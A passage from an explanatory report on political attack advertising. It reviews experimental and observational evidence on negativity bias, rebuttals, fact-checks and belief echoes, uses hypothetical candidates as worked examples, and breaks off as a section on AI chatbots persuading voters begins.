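|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, positive | 54% | 46% | – |
| Two candidates, calm attack | 46% | 54% | – |
| Two candidates, aggressive attack | 32.5% | 67.5% | – |
| Three candidates, positive | 29.4% | 34.7% | 35.9% |
| Three candidates, calm attack | 17.0% | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| Three candidates, aggressive attack | 14.9% | 30.7% | 54.4% |

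With two candidates, some people who disliked the attack had to vote for its target. With three, they could vote for neither the attacker nor the target, and the third candidate gained 17 points when one rival calmly attacked the other. The direction of these effects is more informative than their size, which is far larger than for real American ads, probably because participants knew almost nothing else about the candidates.

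The earlier race between Ortiz and Lind shows why this matters for measuring an attack advantage. Suppose a third candidate, Reyes, joins the race, and Ortiz can run either the hospital attack or the positive ad about reopening the hospital. The attack moves 6 points of support away from Lind, 2 to Ortiz and 4 to Reyes, and also moves 3 points from Ortiz to Reyes. The positive ad wins Ortiz 1 point from each rival.

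| | Ortiz | Lind | Reyes | Net effect for Ortiz against Lind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any ad | 35% | 37% | 28% | – |
| After the attack | 34% | 31% | 35% | +5 |
| After the positive ad | 37% | 36% | 27% | +3 |

The attack advantage is 5 − 3, or +2, yet Reyes wins if the sponsor runs the attack, and Ortiz would have won with the positive ad. In a contest like this, the sponsor's lead over the strongest rival is a better measure. The attack moves that lead from −2 to −1, and the positive ad moves it from −2 to +1.

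### The case that attacks work better

Some marketing researchers read the evidence differently. In *Why Negative Campaign Ads Work*, which Goizueta Business School published during the 2026 Senate races, Emory professor David Schweidel argues that attack advertising "tends to move the needle more so than positive advertising". His evidence includes his study with Wang and Lewis, *A Border Strategy Analysis of Ad Source and Message Tone*, which covers the 2010 and 2012 Senate elections.

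Like Bird and Peress, the researchers used the borders of television markets, in this case those between neighboring counties in the same state. People on either side vote in the same race and tend to be similar but see different amounts of advertising. The researchers compared county votes along these borders with the amount and tone of the advertising on each side.

*Does negative political advertising actually work?* (INFORMS, 2018), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that negative ads significantly affected vote shares but positive ads did not. The effect was small. If the 0.015 percent estimate given earlier is a proportional change, 10 percent more attack ads would raise a 48 percent vote share to about 48.07 percent.

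This design has an advantage over survey experiments because it measures votes after months of advertising, so the result includes the effects of any replies from opponents and any backlash. Most survey experiments ask for opinions minutes after one ad. If people remember attacks longer than positive ads, as the older meta-analysis weakly suggests, an immediate survey would miss part of the attacks' advantage. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of some ads may last longer than others and that there is little evidence on which ones do.

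But campaigns chose their tone in each market. A campaign may start attacking just as the local press reports damaging news about the opponent, and the estimated effect of the ads could then include the effect of the news. Finding that one effect was statistically significant and the other wasn't also doesn't show that attacks beat positive ads, because the two estimates could still be close together.

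The studies disagree less than they first appear to. In the 2016 experiments, the estimated effect on vote choice was 2.8 points larger for attack ads, and Hewitt and colleagues' archive shows some sign that positive ads do worse. Both results are consistent with a modest advantage for attacks in American two-party races, but neither establishes one. The results on sponsors also agree in direction. INFORMS reports that candidates' negative ads were about twice as effective as those from political action committees. Coppock and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two kinds of sponsor, but their estimated effect on votes was 2.3 points lower for the committees' ads.

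Schweidel's explanation is that attacks often rely on fear or anger and so arouse people more, but the experiments give it less support. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, assistants coded ads for anger, and anger did not consistently predict which ads persuaded people.

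## Negativity bias in attention, memory and judgment

Schweidel's point about fear and anger is an example of what psychologists call negativity bias, the tendency to respond more strongly to bad things than to good ones. If this bias governs how people vote, an attack should work better than an equally strong positive message. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the ad studies.

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues made the best-known case for negativity bias in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001). They argued that a bad event affects people more than a good event of the same type, so losing $50 upsets people more than gaining $50 pleases them. Their review covers many areas, including marriage, learning, health and first impressions. In one housing study, living close together predicted who became enemies even more strongly than who became friends. They found no area in which good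 was consistently stronger, although they thought many good events could outweigh a single bad one.

The review's method supports a broad claim better than a precise one. Baumeister and colleagues started from about 100 replies to a request on a psychologists' mailing list and did not search the literature systematically. They gave more weight to agreement across topics than to the strength of the evidence on each. The review lists many examples but gives no average effect that a campaign could use.

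That same year, Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided the bias into four parts. Two of them matter most here. "Negative potency" means that a bad event has more effect than a good event of equal objective size. "Negativity dominance" means that people judge a mixture of good and bad more harshly than the parts would suggest. Suppose losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, which is potency. If someone who loses $100 and wins $150 still ends up unhappy, that is dominance, because the two feelings should have canceled out. A candidate like Lind would then have trouble making up for closing a hospital with an achievement that voters value just as much. (The other two parts are that bad events loom larger more quickly as they approach, and that people draw finer distinctions among bad things.)

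### Why bad news might count for more

One explanation for negativity bias in judgment is that bad behavior is rarer than good behavior and therefore reveals more about a person. Suppose voters think half of all county commissioners are honest, and that honest ones report their donations properly 95 percent of the time and dishonest ones 80 percent. A voter who learns that a commissioner named Lind reported a donation properly should raise their estimate that Lind is honest from 50 to 54 percent, which is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80). A voter who learns that Lind hid a donation should lower it to 20 percent, or 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20). The bad news changes the estimate by 30 points and the good news by about 4, even though the voter reasons correctly in both cases.

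This explanation also predicts when the bias should reverse. Rozin and Royzman report that good news counts for more when people judge ability, because outstanding achievements are as rare as immoral acts. An ad about how Ortiz rescued a failing school might therefore sway voters more than an attack on Lind's competence. Voters who already believe that most politicians hide donations learn little from hearing that Lind did. Running many AI-made attacks could make each one less effective in the same way, although no experiment described here tests this.

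The other explanation is that losses matter more to people than gains. People typically demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay for it. Rozin and Royzman cite a 1975 study by Bloom and Price of American presidential elections, in which economic downturns reduced the vote for the incumbent's party and upturns had almost no effect. The study is evidence about actual votes. But voters live through a recession themselves, whereas they hear about Lind's donations from a rival who wants to win.

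### Attention

Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir tested negativity bias on 1,156 people in 17 countries. Each person watched seven news stories, some positive and some negative, while sensors recorded skin conductance and heart rate variability (Warren, 2019, *People’s responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market*). These are signs of arousal and attention that don't depend on self-reports. Both were higher on average during the negative stories.

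Individual responses varied widely around the average. Many people showed no change, or a weaker response, as a story became more negative. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* also reports no statistically significant bias in some countries, and concludes that there is a large audience for positive news too.

A Dutch replication with 97 people casts some doubt on the finding. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, used four of the original clips, including ones about a fire in a Peruvian town and zoo gorillas released into the wild. The effect of negativity on skin conductance was less than half the original (0.019 compared with 0.042 in standardized units). With so few people, it was not reliably different from zero or from the original result. Participants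 rated the positive clips as more arousing (6.45 compared with 4.76 on a nine-point scale), and their ratings had almost no correlation with their skin conductance. The negative clips made people feel worse and frown more, so the bias may have more to do with unpleasant feelings than with arousal.

Clicks are closer to what a campaign cares about. From 2013 to 2015, the website Upworthy tested its headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. Those changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 percent, so one more negative word added only about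 3 clicks per 10,000 views.

Negative words raised clicks most in headlines about government and the economy, which may favor attackers, but other results are less favorable to them. Sad words raised clicks, but words expressing fear lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Moral language also lowered clicks and weakened the effect of negative words, which matters because many attacks are moral accusations. Robertson and colleagues counted dictionary words such as "wrong" and "awful", so a headline could score as negative without criticizing anyone. Upworthy's editors also chose the wording, so negative headlines may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers' adjustments for length and complexity did not account for.

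### Memory and second impressions

Voters have to remember something of an ad seen in September for it to affect their vote in November. *The meta-analyses of negative campaigning* found slightly better memory for attacks, and experiments on storytelling also suggest that people remember negative material better. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* describes one in which people retold stories in a chain. They recalled more from stories about negative events, and ambiguous events became negative as the stories were retold. Voters who repeat a vague report about Lind's hospital vote might make it more negative even if Ortiz is not involved.

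The evidence on long-term memory is mixed. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that bad information affects memory more than good information does, at least in the short term, but some studies found that people remember pleasant events better. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that people suppress painful memories to protect their self-image. If so, this bias toward pleasant memories may not help Lind, since voters have little reason to suppress bad memories of a politician.

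Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2014), in *Sticky Prospects*, proposed that a description in terms of losses stays in the mind and resists a later description in terms of gains. This could affect how well a candidate can answer bad news with good news. Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, tested the idea with 1,212 Americans and an imaginary governor. All read that budget cuts had threatened 10,000 jobs. Half then read that 40 percent of the jobs had been saved under the governor, and the rest read that 60 percent had been lost. After rating the governor against an opponent, they read the same fact in the opposite terms and rated both again.

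Among people who weren't told the candidates' parties, switching from positive to negative moved preferences by 19.96 points on a 100-point scale, while switching from negative to positive moved them by 12.17. The difference between these shifts is d = 0.40, which is large compared with the ad effects described earlier. Naming the parties didn't detectably change this gap in a general election or a primary, even though people strongly favored their own party's governor. So partisanship alone doesn't explain why negativity bias is hard to find in votes.

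The experiment is limited as evidence about political attacks. It took about five minutes, so it can't show how long the asymmetry lasts. Neither description came from a rival, so voters had nobody to resent for going negative. The negative wording also used the larger number, 60 instead of 40, which may explain some of the difference.

*Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* later reported two experiments in which the bias was weaker when the second description was about a different thing, but not when the original thing was only renamed. A bad first impression of Lind would therefore reduce the effect of good news about someone else less than the effect of good news about Lind. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, studied the opposite case, in which the positive description persists.

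### Persuasion

If losses weigh more than gains, messages about losses should persuade better. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly in health campaigns, by giving the same advice in two ways. A gain-framed message describes the benefits of following the advice, and a loss-framed message describes the disadvantages of ignoring it.

Gain-framed and loss-framed messages differ very little in persuasiveness. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) pooled 53 studies of messages about screening and other ways to detect disease, with 9,145 participants. Loss frames did better, but the correlation was only 0.04, or a d of about 0.08. Across 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, with 21,656 participants, gain frames did better by a correlation of 0.03, apparently because of studies on dental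 hygiene. *The Relative Effectiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages in Charity Advertising* found no significant difference across 27 studies. Critics of such averages object that results vary a lot between studies, so a loss frame could still work well for some audiences or topics.

These studies test whether the greater weight people give to losses carries over into persuasion, and on average it hardly does. They don't directly test attack ads, because loss framing is different from attacking an opponent. "Without Ortiz, the hospital stays closed" is a loss-framed message that never mentions Lind, and a campaign could equally attack Lind for blocking something good.

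In public-opinion experiments on a range of social problems, describing a problem in negative terms upset people more and made them judge it more serious and more deserving of government attention. But people were no more willing to support a policy that promised to reduce a bad outcome than one that promised to increase a good one.

Defenders of negativity bias can reply that these comparisons don't hold everything else equal. In the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the 2001 review's authors said that researchers keep looking for real exceptions under equal conditions and never seem to find them. Rozin and Royzman, who also believe in the bias, call it "far from universal". They cite evidence that bad outweighs good only when both are strong, and that people tend to see fairly neutral things as mildly positive.

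Good and bad events are hard to match in size outside a laboratory. Researchers can compare $100 lost with $100 won, but there is no common unit for a closed hospital and a rescued school. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison of lottery winners with people paralyzed in accidents has the same problem. A campaign, moreover, chooses between the best attack and the best positive ad it can make, and these need not be equally strong. If its opponent has a clean record, the positive ad may be far stronger to begin with.

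### From noticing to voting

An attack has to pass through several steps before it changes a vote, and an advantage at one step can disappear at the next. Suppose Ortiz shows an attack to 1,000 people and a positive ad to another 1,000. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Attack | Positive ad |
|---|---|---|
| See the ad | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice it | 600 | 500 |
| Remember it on Election Day | 300 | 200 |
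| Believe it | 120 | 120 |
| Change their opinion of the candidate in it | 80 | 60 |
| Switch their vote to Ortiz | 6 | 6 |

Fifty percent more people remember the attack, but fewer of them believe it, perhaps because they know who paid for it. None of the experiments above tests whether people believe a claim. Boydstun and colleagues presented the job figures as fact, and Upworthy recorded only whether people clicked.

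The attack then regains a lead, because people who believe it react more strongly. It loses that lead too if the people most ready to think worse of Lind were already voting for Ortiz. If 1 percent of the 600 people who noticed the attack abandon Ortiz over it, those 6 lost votes cancel the whole gain. Negativity bias might add to this backlash, since an unpleasant attack is also negative information about the candidate who made it.

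The steps don't always come in this order. Someone may forget the charge and go on disliking Lind, or keep disliking Lind after learning that the charge was false. We therefore can't tell whether attacks win votes from how much attention they get or how well people remember them. That requires studies of votes, and the pooled ones found no reliable advantage for attacks.

### Feeds that reward engagement

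Many social media feeds show a post to more people when early viewers click on it, share it or comment. Here a small advantage in attention can matter even if attacks persuade no better. Suppose a feed first shows each post to 1,000 people, and each view leads on average to r more views, where r is less than 1. Then

total views = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r)

When r is 0.80, a positive post gets 5,000 views. If an attack draws 5 percent more engagement, its r is 0.84 and it gets 6,250 views, 25 percent more than the positive post. The attack would move more opinion in total if its net effect per view was more than 80 percent of the positive post's.

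Some evidence supports the assumption about engagement. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the pattern in its title, and Robertson and colleagues note that studies of sharing have found larger effects than their own study found for clicks. They also suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. But *Linguistic effects on news headline success* reports that earlier research conflicts on which emotions appeal to people, and none of these studies measured how a ranked feed affects opinions of a candidate.

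Extra views may also be worth less than the first ones. People who share an attack on Lind probably have many friends who already dislike Lind. Furious comments from Lind's supporters could also count as engagement, so the feed might spread an attack because people hate it.

Generative AI makes it easy for a campaign to optimize for engagement without meaning to. Upworthy commonly required its editors to write 25 headlines for a story before picking some to test, and a language model can write that many in seconds. If Ortiz's staff let software keep whichever version gets the most clicks, the campaign's posts will probably become more negative over time, whether or not that wins votes. The randomized ad tests in the previous section avoid this problem because they select ads by their effect on opinions and vote choice.

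## Rebuttals and corrections after an attack

Most of the ad experiments described so far measured opinions before the target could reply. In real campaigns, targets usually do reply, so an attack that beats a positive ad in a ten-minute survey may still do worse by Election Day.

Suppose Ortiz falsely accuses Lind of hiding a donation, and Lind publishes the form that lists the donation. This reply could change whether voters believe the charge, how they feel about Lind and how they feel about Ortiz. Voters might accept that Lind reported the donation and still like Lind less than before the charge. Or they might like Lind as much as before and think no worse of Ortiz. Only the feelings about the two candidates count toward the net effect, but most of the research measures belief in the charge.

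### How much belief a correction removes

Suppose people who never heard the charge think there is a 20 percent chance that Lind hid a donation. People who heard only the charge put the chance at 60 percent, and people who also heard a correction put it at 30 percent. The correction effect is the 30-point difference between the last two groups. The persistence effect is the 10-point difference between the corrected group and people who never heard the charge. The correction worked well, since it removed three-quarters of the increase caused by the charge, but it didn't remove all of it.

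Meta-analyses that seem to disagree about corrections often differ in whether they measure the correction's effect or the influence the misinformation still has afterward. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis led by Man-pui Sally Chan, pooled 52 tests with 6,878 people and found that both effects were large. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, by Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), measured the remaining influence in 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a correlation of only 0.05. *Fact-Checking*, a 2020 meta-analysis of 30 tests with 20,963 people, covered political misinformation and found a fairly small average benefit, which was smaller still for campaign statements. *Reply to*, by Chan and Albarracin (2025), gives the correction effect from their 2023 meta-analysis of false claims about science and a correlation of 0.35 from a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter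 and Murphy.

| Meta-analysis | What it measures | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* | Influence the correction removed | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| *Debunking* | Influence left after the correction | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy | Influence the correction removed | about 0.75 |
| *Fact-Checking* | Improvement in political beliefs | 0.29 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Influence left after the correction | about 0.10 |
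| Chan and Albarracin | Influence the correction removed (science) | 0.39 |

The 2017 figures are probably a poor guide to campaigns. In those studies, the false claims themselves had effects of 2.41 to 3.08, many times larger than any effect in the ad tests. Effects of that size are plausible when people read about an invented event and have no reason to doubt it. A voter who hears a charge against Lind usually knows it comes from Lind's opponent.

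Scholars still disagree about the science result. In 2023 Chan and Albarracin combined the two effects into one number by giving persistence a negative sign. They got a d of 0.19, not reliably different from zero, and wrote that attempts to debunk false science claims were on average unsuccessful. Butler and colleagues objected in 2025 that this mixed two different quantities and had misled other researchers into thinking corrections don't work. They counted 18 of 52 papers that made this mistake, while Chan and Albarracin reread the same papers and counted six.

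Butler and colleagues have a point about the combined score. If a false charge raises belief by 40 points and a correction lowers it by 20, the correction and persistence effects are both 20, so the combined score is zero even though the correction removed half the false belief. Chan and Albarracin reply that they never suggested corrections had no effect, and that only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects.

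They also found signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the ones that fail, and those who study the damage that remains after a correction may not publish when they find little. If so, the published averages overstate both the effect of corrections and the remaining damage.

### Damage that outlasts belief

To show that lasting damage is a belief echo, a researcher has to rule out the simpler explanation that people doubted the correction.

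*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which people read a negative claim about a politician and a correction. Thorson checked that they accepted the correction, then compared their opinion of the politician with that of people who never saw the claim. The claim continued to affect opinions after it had been discredited, even when the correction came immediately, so a faster reply would not have prevented the effect.

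Thorson's earlier dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways an echo can form. An affective echo is largely unconscious and arises because the charge affects feelings more than the correction does. Thorson's results suggest it occurs among supporters of both parties. A cognitive echo comes from conscious reasoning, in which the voter knows the charge is false but takes it as a sign that other bad things about the politician are probably true. People are more likely to reason this way when the charge fits their political views.

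Cognitive echoes can be rational. Suppose voters think half of all commissioners are honest, and that 20 percent of honest commissioners and 30 percent of dishonest ones face a false accusation at some point. A voter who learns that someone falsely accused Lind should lower the estimated chance that Lind is honest from 50 to 40 percent (0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.30)). More proof about the donation won't help, because the voter already agrees that Lind reported it. Lind would do better to show that Ortiz makes false charges against everyone.

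*Beliefs Don't Always Persevere* (Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, 2013) describes two earlier experiments with similar results. In John Bullock's 2007 experiment, people read that a hypothetical Republican Senate candidate held unpopular positions on the environment and education. They then learned that the researcher had made the positions up but still disapproved of the candidate more, especially if they were Democrats. In Cobb's experiment, also from 2007, a mock newspaper article implied that a politician had broken campaign finance law. A second article explained that a third party had made an accounting error. Readers agreed that the politician was completely innocent but still gave the politician lower ratings than people who had read only a biography.

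Both politicians were fictional, so the size of these echoes is hard to apply to an election. Participants knew so little about the politician that one charge could make up much of their impression. But the corrections were also beyond dispute, which Lind can't count on because Ortiz may insist that the charge is true.

### When praise turns out to be false

Positive messages can also contain false claims. If false praise still helped a candidate after correction as much as a false attack still hurt one, belief echoes would give attackers no advantage over candidates who exaggerate their own achievements.

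Cobb and colleagues tested this with 323 students and a fictional state senator named Michael Davis. The students rated Davis after reading a biography, again after a false news story, and a third time after a correction. The story described Davis either as the sponsor of a bill giving free college tuition or as the opponent who had stopped it. The correction explained that the newspaper had confused Davis with another senator of the same surname. Some students rated only Michael Davis, and others rated both senators. These are Michael Davis's average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

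| False story | Senators rated | Before the story | After the story | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the bill | Michael only | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Stopped the bill | Both | 6.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Sponsored the bill | Michael only | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Sponsored the bill | Both | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 |

When students rated only Michael, the correction repaired three-quarters of the damage from the negative story. When they rated both senators, it repaired nearly all of the damage, and the remaining 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two versions could also be due to chance, but if it is real, it is a little encouraging for targets, since voters in an election compare candidates.

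When the praise was corrected, by contrast, students liked Davis less than they had before they read any story, even though the newspaper had made the mistake. An earlier study with 253 students found the same thing. In a third study with 997 students, some learned that Davis had not yet been in office when the bill passed, so nobody could fault Davis for failing to sponsor it. Their ratings of Davis fell just as they had with the ordinary correction.

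Cobb and colleagues think people try to subtract the influence of a false claim but misjudge how large it was. In their account, people underestimate the effect of false criticism and so correct for it too little, but overestimate the effect of false praise and correct for it too much.

For a candidate willing to lie, this creates an attack advantage. Suppose the same changes applied to Ortiz and Lind. After a correction, a false attack would leave Lind down 0.5 points (a net effect of +0.5), while a false boast would leave Ortiz down 1.3 points (a net effect of −1.3), so the attack advantage would be 1.8 points on the ten-point scale. This assumes that voters don't blame Ortiz for the false attack, which the experiment couldn't test because participants were told a newspaper was to blame. The advantage also disappears if Ortiz has something true to boast about, since there would be nothing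 to correct.

### Fact-checks in presidential campaigns

Experiments with real politicians find much smaller changes in feelings. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested fact-checks of two claims that Donald Trump used against Hillary Clinton in 2016. The first, from his convention speech, suggested that crime was rising steeply. About 4,200 people in two samples read either an article about birdwatching or a news article about the speech. Some versions of the news article added FBI figures showing a long decline in violent crime. Others included both the figures and a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who questioned the figures or the FBI's motives.

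Trump's supporters accepted much of the correction. In one sample, their average belief that crime had risen was 4.17 on a five-point scale after the uncorrected article and 3.31 with the fact-check. When the article also included Manafort's denial, the average was 3.62, so the denial seems to have undone about a third of the correction's effect. The other sample showed a similar pattern. Trump's supporters also rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it contained the fact-check, even though it changed their beliefs about crime.

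Their opinion of Trump did not reliably change, and the articles did not change anyone's opinion of Clinton. But the study does not rule out that the fact-check hurt the attacker somewhat. Among Trump's supporters, the fact-check lowered his favorability by an estimated 0.10 points in one sample and 0.21 in the other, on a five-point scale. Both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the second equals about 5 points on a 0–100 scale, several times the effect of an average campaign ad.

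The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, so participants had little chance to see other fact-checks beforehand. Half of them read a correction of Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. The correction made supporters of both candidates more accurate about unemployment there. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen it were less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to plan to vote for him.

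Neither claim accused Clinton of personal wrongdoing, so correcting them did not clear Clinton of anything. Coppock, Gross and colleagues, including Thorson, come closer to the situation of a candidate under attack in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2023). In the last two months of the 2020 campaign, they ran eight experiments with 17,681 people and 21 false claims that had spread widely online. One was that Amy Coney Barrett had made homophobic remarks. For each claim, they randomly assigned people to see nothing, the claim alone, or the claim followed by a PolitiFact fact-check.

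The claims raised false belief by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. The defense therefore had a larger effect on belief than the attack, and people who saw both ended up believing the claim about 6 points less than people who had seen neither.

Neither the claims nor the fact-checks changed people's ratings of how they felt about the target by as much as half a point out of 100. A belief echo can't be larger than the original damage, which was tiny here. This suggests that echoes matter less for famous politicians, about whom people have already made up their minds, though it doesn't refute Thorson's experiments. Echoes for a little-known county commissioner like Lind would probably fall somewhere between those for Barrett and the fictional senator. Coppock and colleagues also note that the harm could build up over many false claims, which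 their experiments didn't test.

It is less settled whether voters punish the attacker. Two further experiments in Thorson's dissertation found that voters punish politicians for making false claims. The 2016 experiments found no reliable penalty for Trump, perhaps because opinions of him were already so firm. If that is the reason, false attacks are riskier for a new candidate like Ortiz than for a president.

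### What the target can say

Lind could deny the charge, explain why it is wrong, attack Ortiz in return, or ignore it. The evidence best supports explaining. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose director co-wrote the 2017 meta-analysis, calling a claim false or explaining it briefly is largely ineffective, and more detailed corrections work better. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* similarly reports that a refutation, which tells people why the claim was wrong, works better than a bare retraction. The explanation should account for the facts at least as well as the charge did. For example, Lind could say, "The donation is on page 4 of the June report, under the company's old name," which shows voters how Ortiz's staff might have missed it. Saying only "That is a lie" would leave voters wondering where the charge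 came from.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they fit the audience's worldview and when the original source of the claim delivers them. Lind is unlikely to get a retraction from Ortiz, but might get one from a newspaper that repeated the charge. Fact-checkers can also help. The Polarization Research Lab cites a 2015 study by Kim Fridkin, Patrick Kenney and Amanda Wintersieck as evidence that fact-checks effectively counter attack ads containing misinformation. Wintersieck also found in 2017 that people rated a candidate's debate performance higher when a fact-check confirmed that the candidate was truthful. Lind might therefore benefit from a fact-check confirming the reply, as well as from one refuting the attack.

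Counterattacking seems to work less well than replying with a positive ad. In an online experiment with 1,380 people and a hypothetical campaign, attack ads hurt both candidates but hurt the target more. Targets recovered their standing when they replied with a positive ad, but counterattacking hurt them more than it hurt the original attacker. The experiment followed an exchange and measured both candidates, as a test of attack advantage should. But it is a single experiment with fictional candidates, and a real candidate with strong material might still gain by hitting back.

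The success of the positive reply also matters for attacks that are true. Research on corrections assumes that the claim is false, but Lind did vote to close the hospital, so a fact-checker can't help. Lind can explain the vote, perhaps by saying that the hospital was about to lose its license, or change the subject. The experiment suggests that changing the subject can work.

The case for complete silence is that it costs nothing and the effects of attacks often fade on their own. Silence makes most sense if few people have seen the attack. But none of the experiments described here follows a silent target through to an election, so choosing between silence and a positive ad is still partly guesswork.

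### Warnings before the attack

A target who expects an attack can also answer it in advance. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. The message shows people a weakened form of the false claim, or of the trick behind it, and refutes it before they see the attack. Lind could tell voters in August that Ortiz will misrepresent the donation report and show them what the report says.

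A warning before the attack would remove the attacker's head start, but the evidence doesn't match campaigns well. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* is a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 people. Thirty-five of the studies measured results immediately, while Lind's warning would have to last until the attack arrived. The most common topics were health and climate change, rather than charges against a candidate. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* also suggests that refutations after the fact work better than warnings beforehand.

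Lind also has to guess the charge correctly. If Ortiz never planned to mention the donation, Lind will have raised the subject for nothing. A warning makes more sense for a weakness that is already public, such as the hospital vote, than for one that Ortiz may not know about.

### Is defense inherently weaker?

The usual argument that defenders are at a disadvantage is that their reply comes after the attack, may reach fewer people, demands more attention, and has to repeat the charge.

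Repeating the charge seems to be the least serious problem. Ecker (2020) found substantial evidence that corrections don't spread false claims to people who had never heard them. People who learned of a claim only from its correction did not believe it more than people who had heard neither the claim nor the correction. That result concerns belief in the claim, so it does not rule out a belief echo among voters who first hear of the donation from Lind.

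Voters' limited attention is a bigger handicap for rebuttals. In the 2020 experiments, Coppock and colleagues found that false claims affected different kinds of people about equally, while fact-checks worked better on those who spent more time reading them. They suggest this is because the claims were short and simple, while the fact-checks offered details and evidence. This is a problem for Lind, because detailed explanations persuade best but only if people read them. A language model could draft the explanation faster, but voters would have no more time to read it.

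Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also work less well after a delay, when people have already heard the claim several times, or when the claim came from a credible source. The last finding may help Lind, since few undecided voters would consider Ortiz a neutral source. Outside help involves a trade-off between speed and trust. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies from 2022 to 2025, concludes that fact-checks written by ordinary users are faster. The public generally trusts professional fact-checkers more, but they are often slow. Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with user-written notes in 2025.

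How many people see a correction may matter most. Coppock and colleagues mostly chose popular fact-checks, but over eight weeks those correcting claims that Republicans would like averaged only about 139,000 page views, and those correcting claims that Democrats would like about 45,000. More than 150 million people voted in that election. News coverage and social media spread some fact-checks further, but many people who saw a false claim probably never saw its correction.

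The hospital example from the start of the report shows how much this matters. The attack had a net effect of +3 for Ortiz, and the rebuttal restored 4 points to Lind among people who saw it. If the rebuttal reaches a share *f* of the attack's audience, the average net effect is

net effect after the reply = 3 − (4 + p) × f

Here p is any extra loss that the reply causes Ortiz, for instance by exposing a distortion. If p is 0, Lind has to reach three-quarters of the audience to cancel the attack's net effect. If p is 2 points, reaching half is enough.

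Lind's rebuttal can make the attack a worse choice than the positive ad without reaching enough people to undo the attack. The positive ad had a net effect of +2. If p is 0 and Lind doesn't answer the positive ad, the attack's net effect falls below +2 once the rebuttal reaches more than a quarter of the attack's audience.

The effect of a rebuttal also has to last until people vote. In the 2020 experiments, 66 percent of the fact-checks' initial effect on belief was still detectable after a week and 50 percent after more than two weeks. In an experiment with 1,841 people on a claim from the 2017 British general election, a fact-check corrected beliefs at first, but the effect was gone by the follow-up survey. The 2020 experiments don't show whether the effect of the false claims would have faded faster than that of the corrections, because at the end of the first survey the researchers showed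 the fact-checks to the people who had seen the false claims. They thought it unethical to leave anyone misinformed.

Fading can help the defender if the reply is the last thing voters hear. If Ortiz attacks in early October and Lind answers in the final week, the attack has had a month to fade by election day and the reply only a few days. An attack on the final weekend favors Ortiz instead, because Lind may not be able to buy airtime or get a fact-check before the polls open.

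## Conversations in which AI argues for or against a candidate or policy

Of the ways to answer a false attack, a detailed explanation has the best evidence behind it, but many voters won't read one. A chatbot may reach these voters because it can explain one point at a time and respond to their doubts. It can also deliver an attack this way. Researchers have run tens of thousands of conversations in which AI argued for a candidate or about a policy. The conversations clearly change opinions, but it is much harder to tell from them whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

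### Chatbots backing candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Half named the policy that mattered most to them, and half named the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to back either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Before and after the conversation, people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

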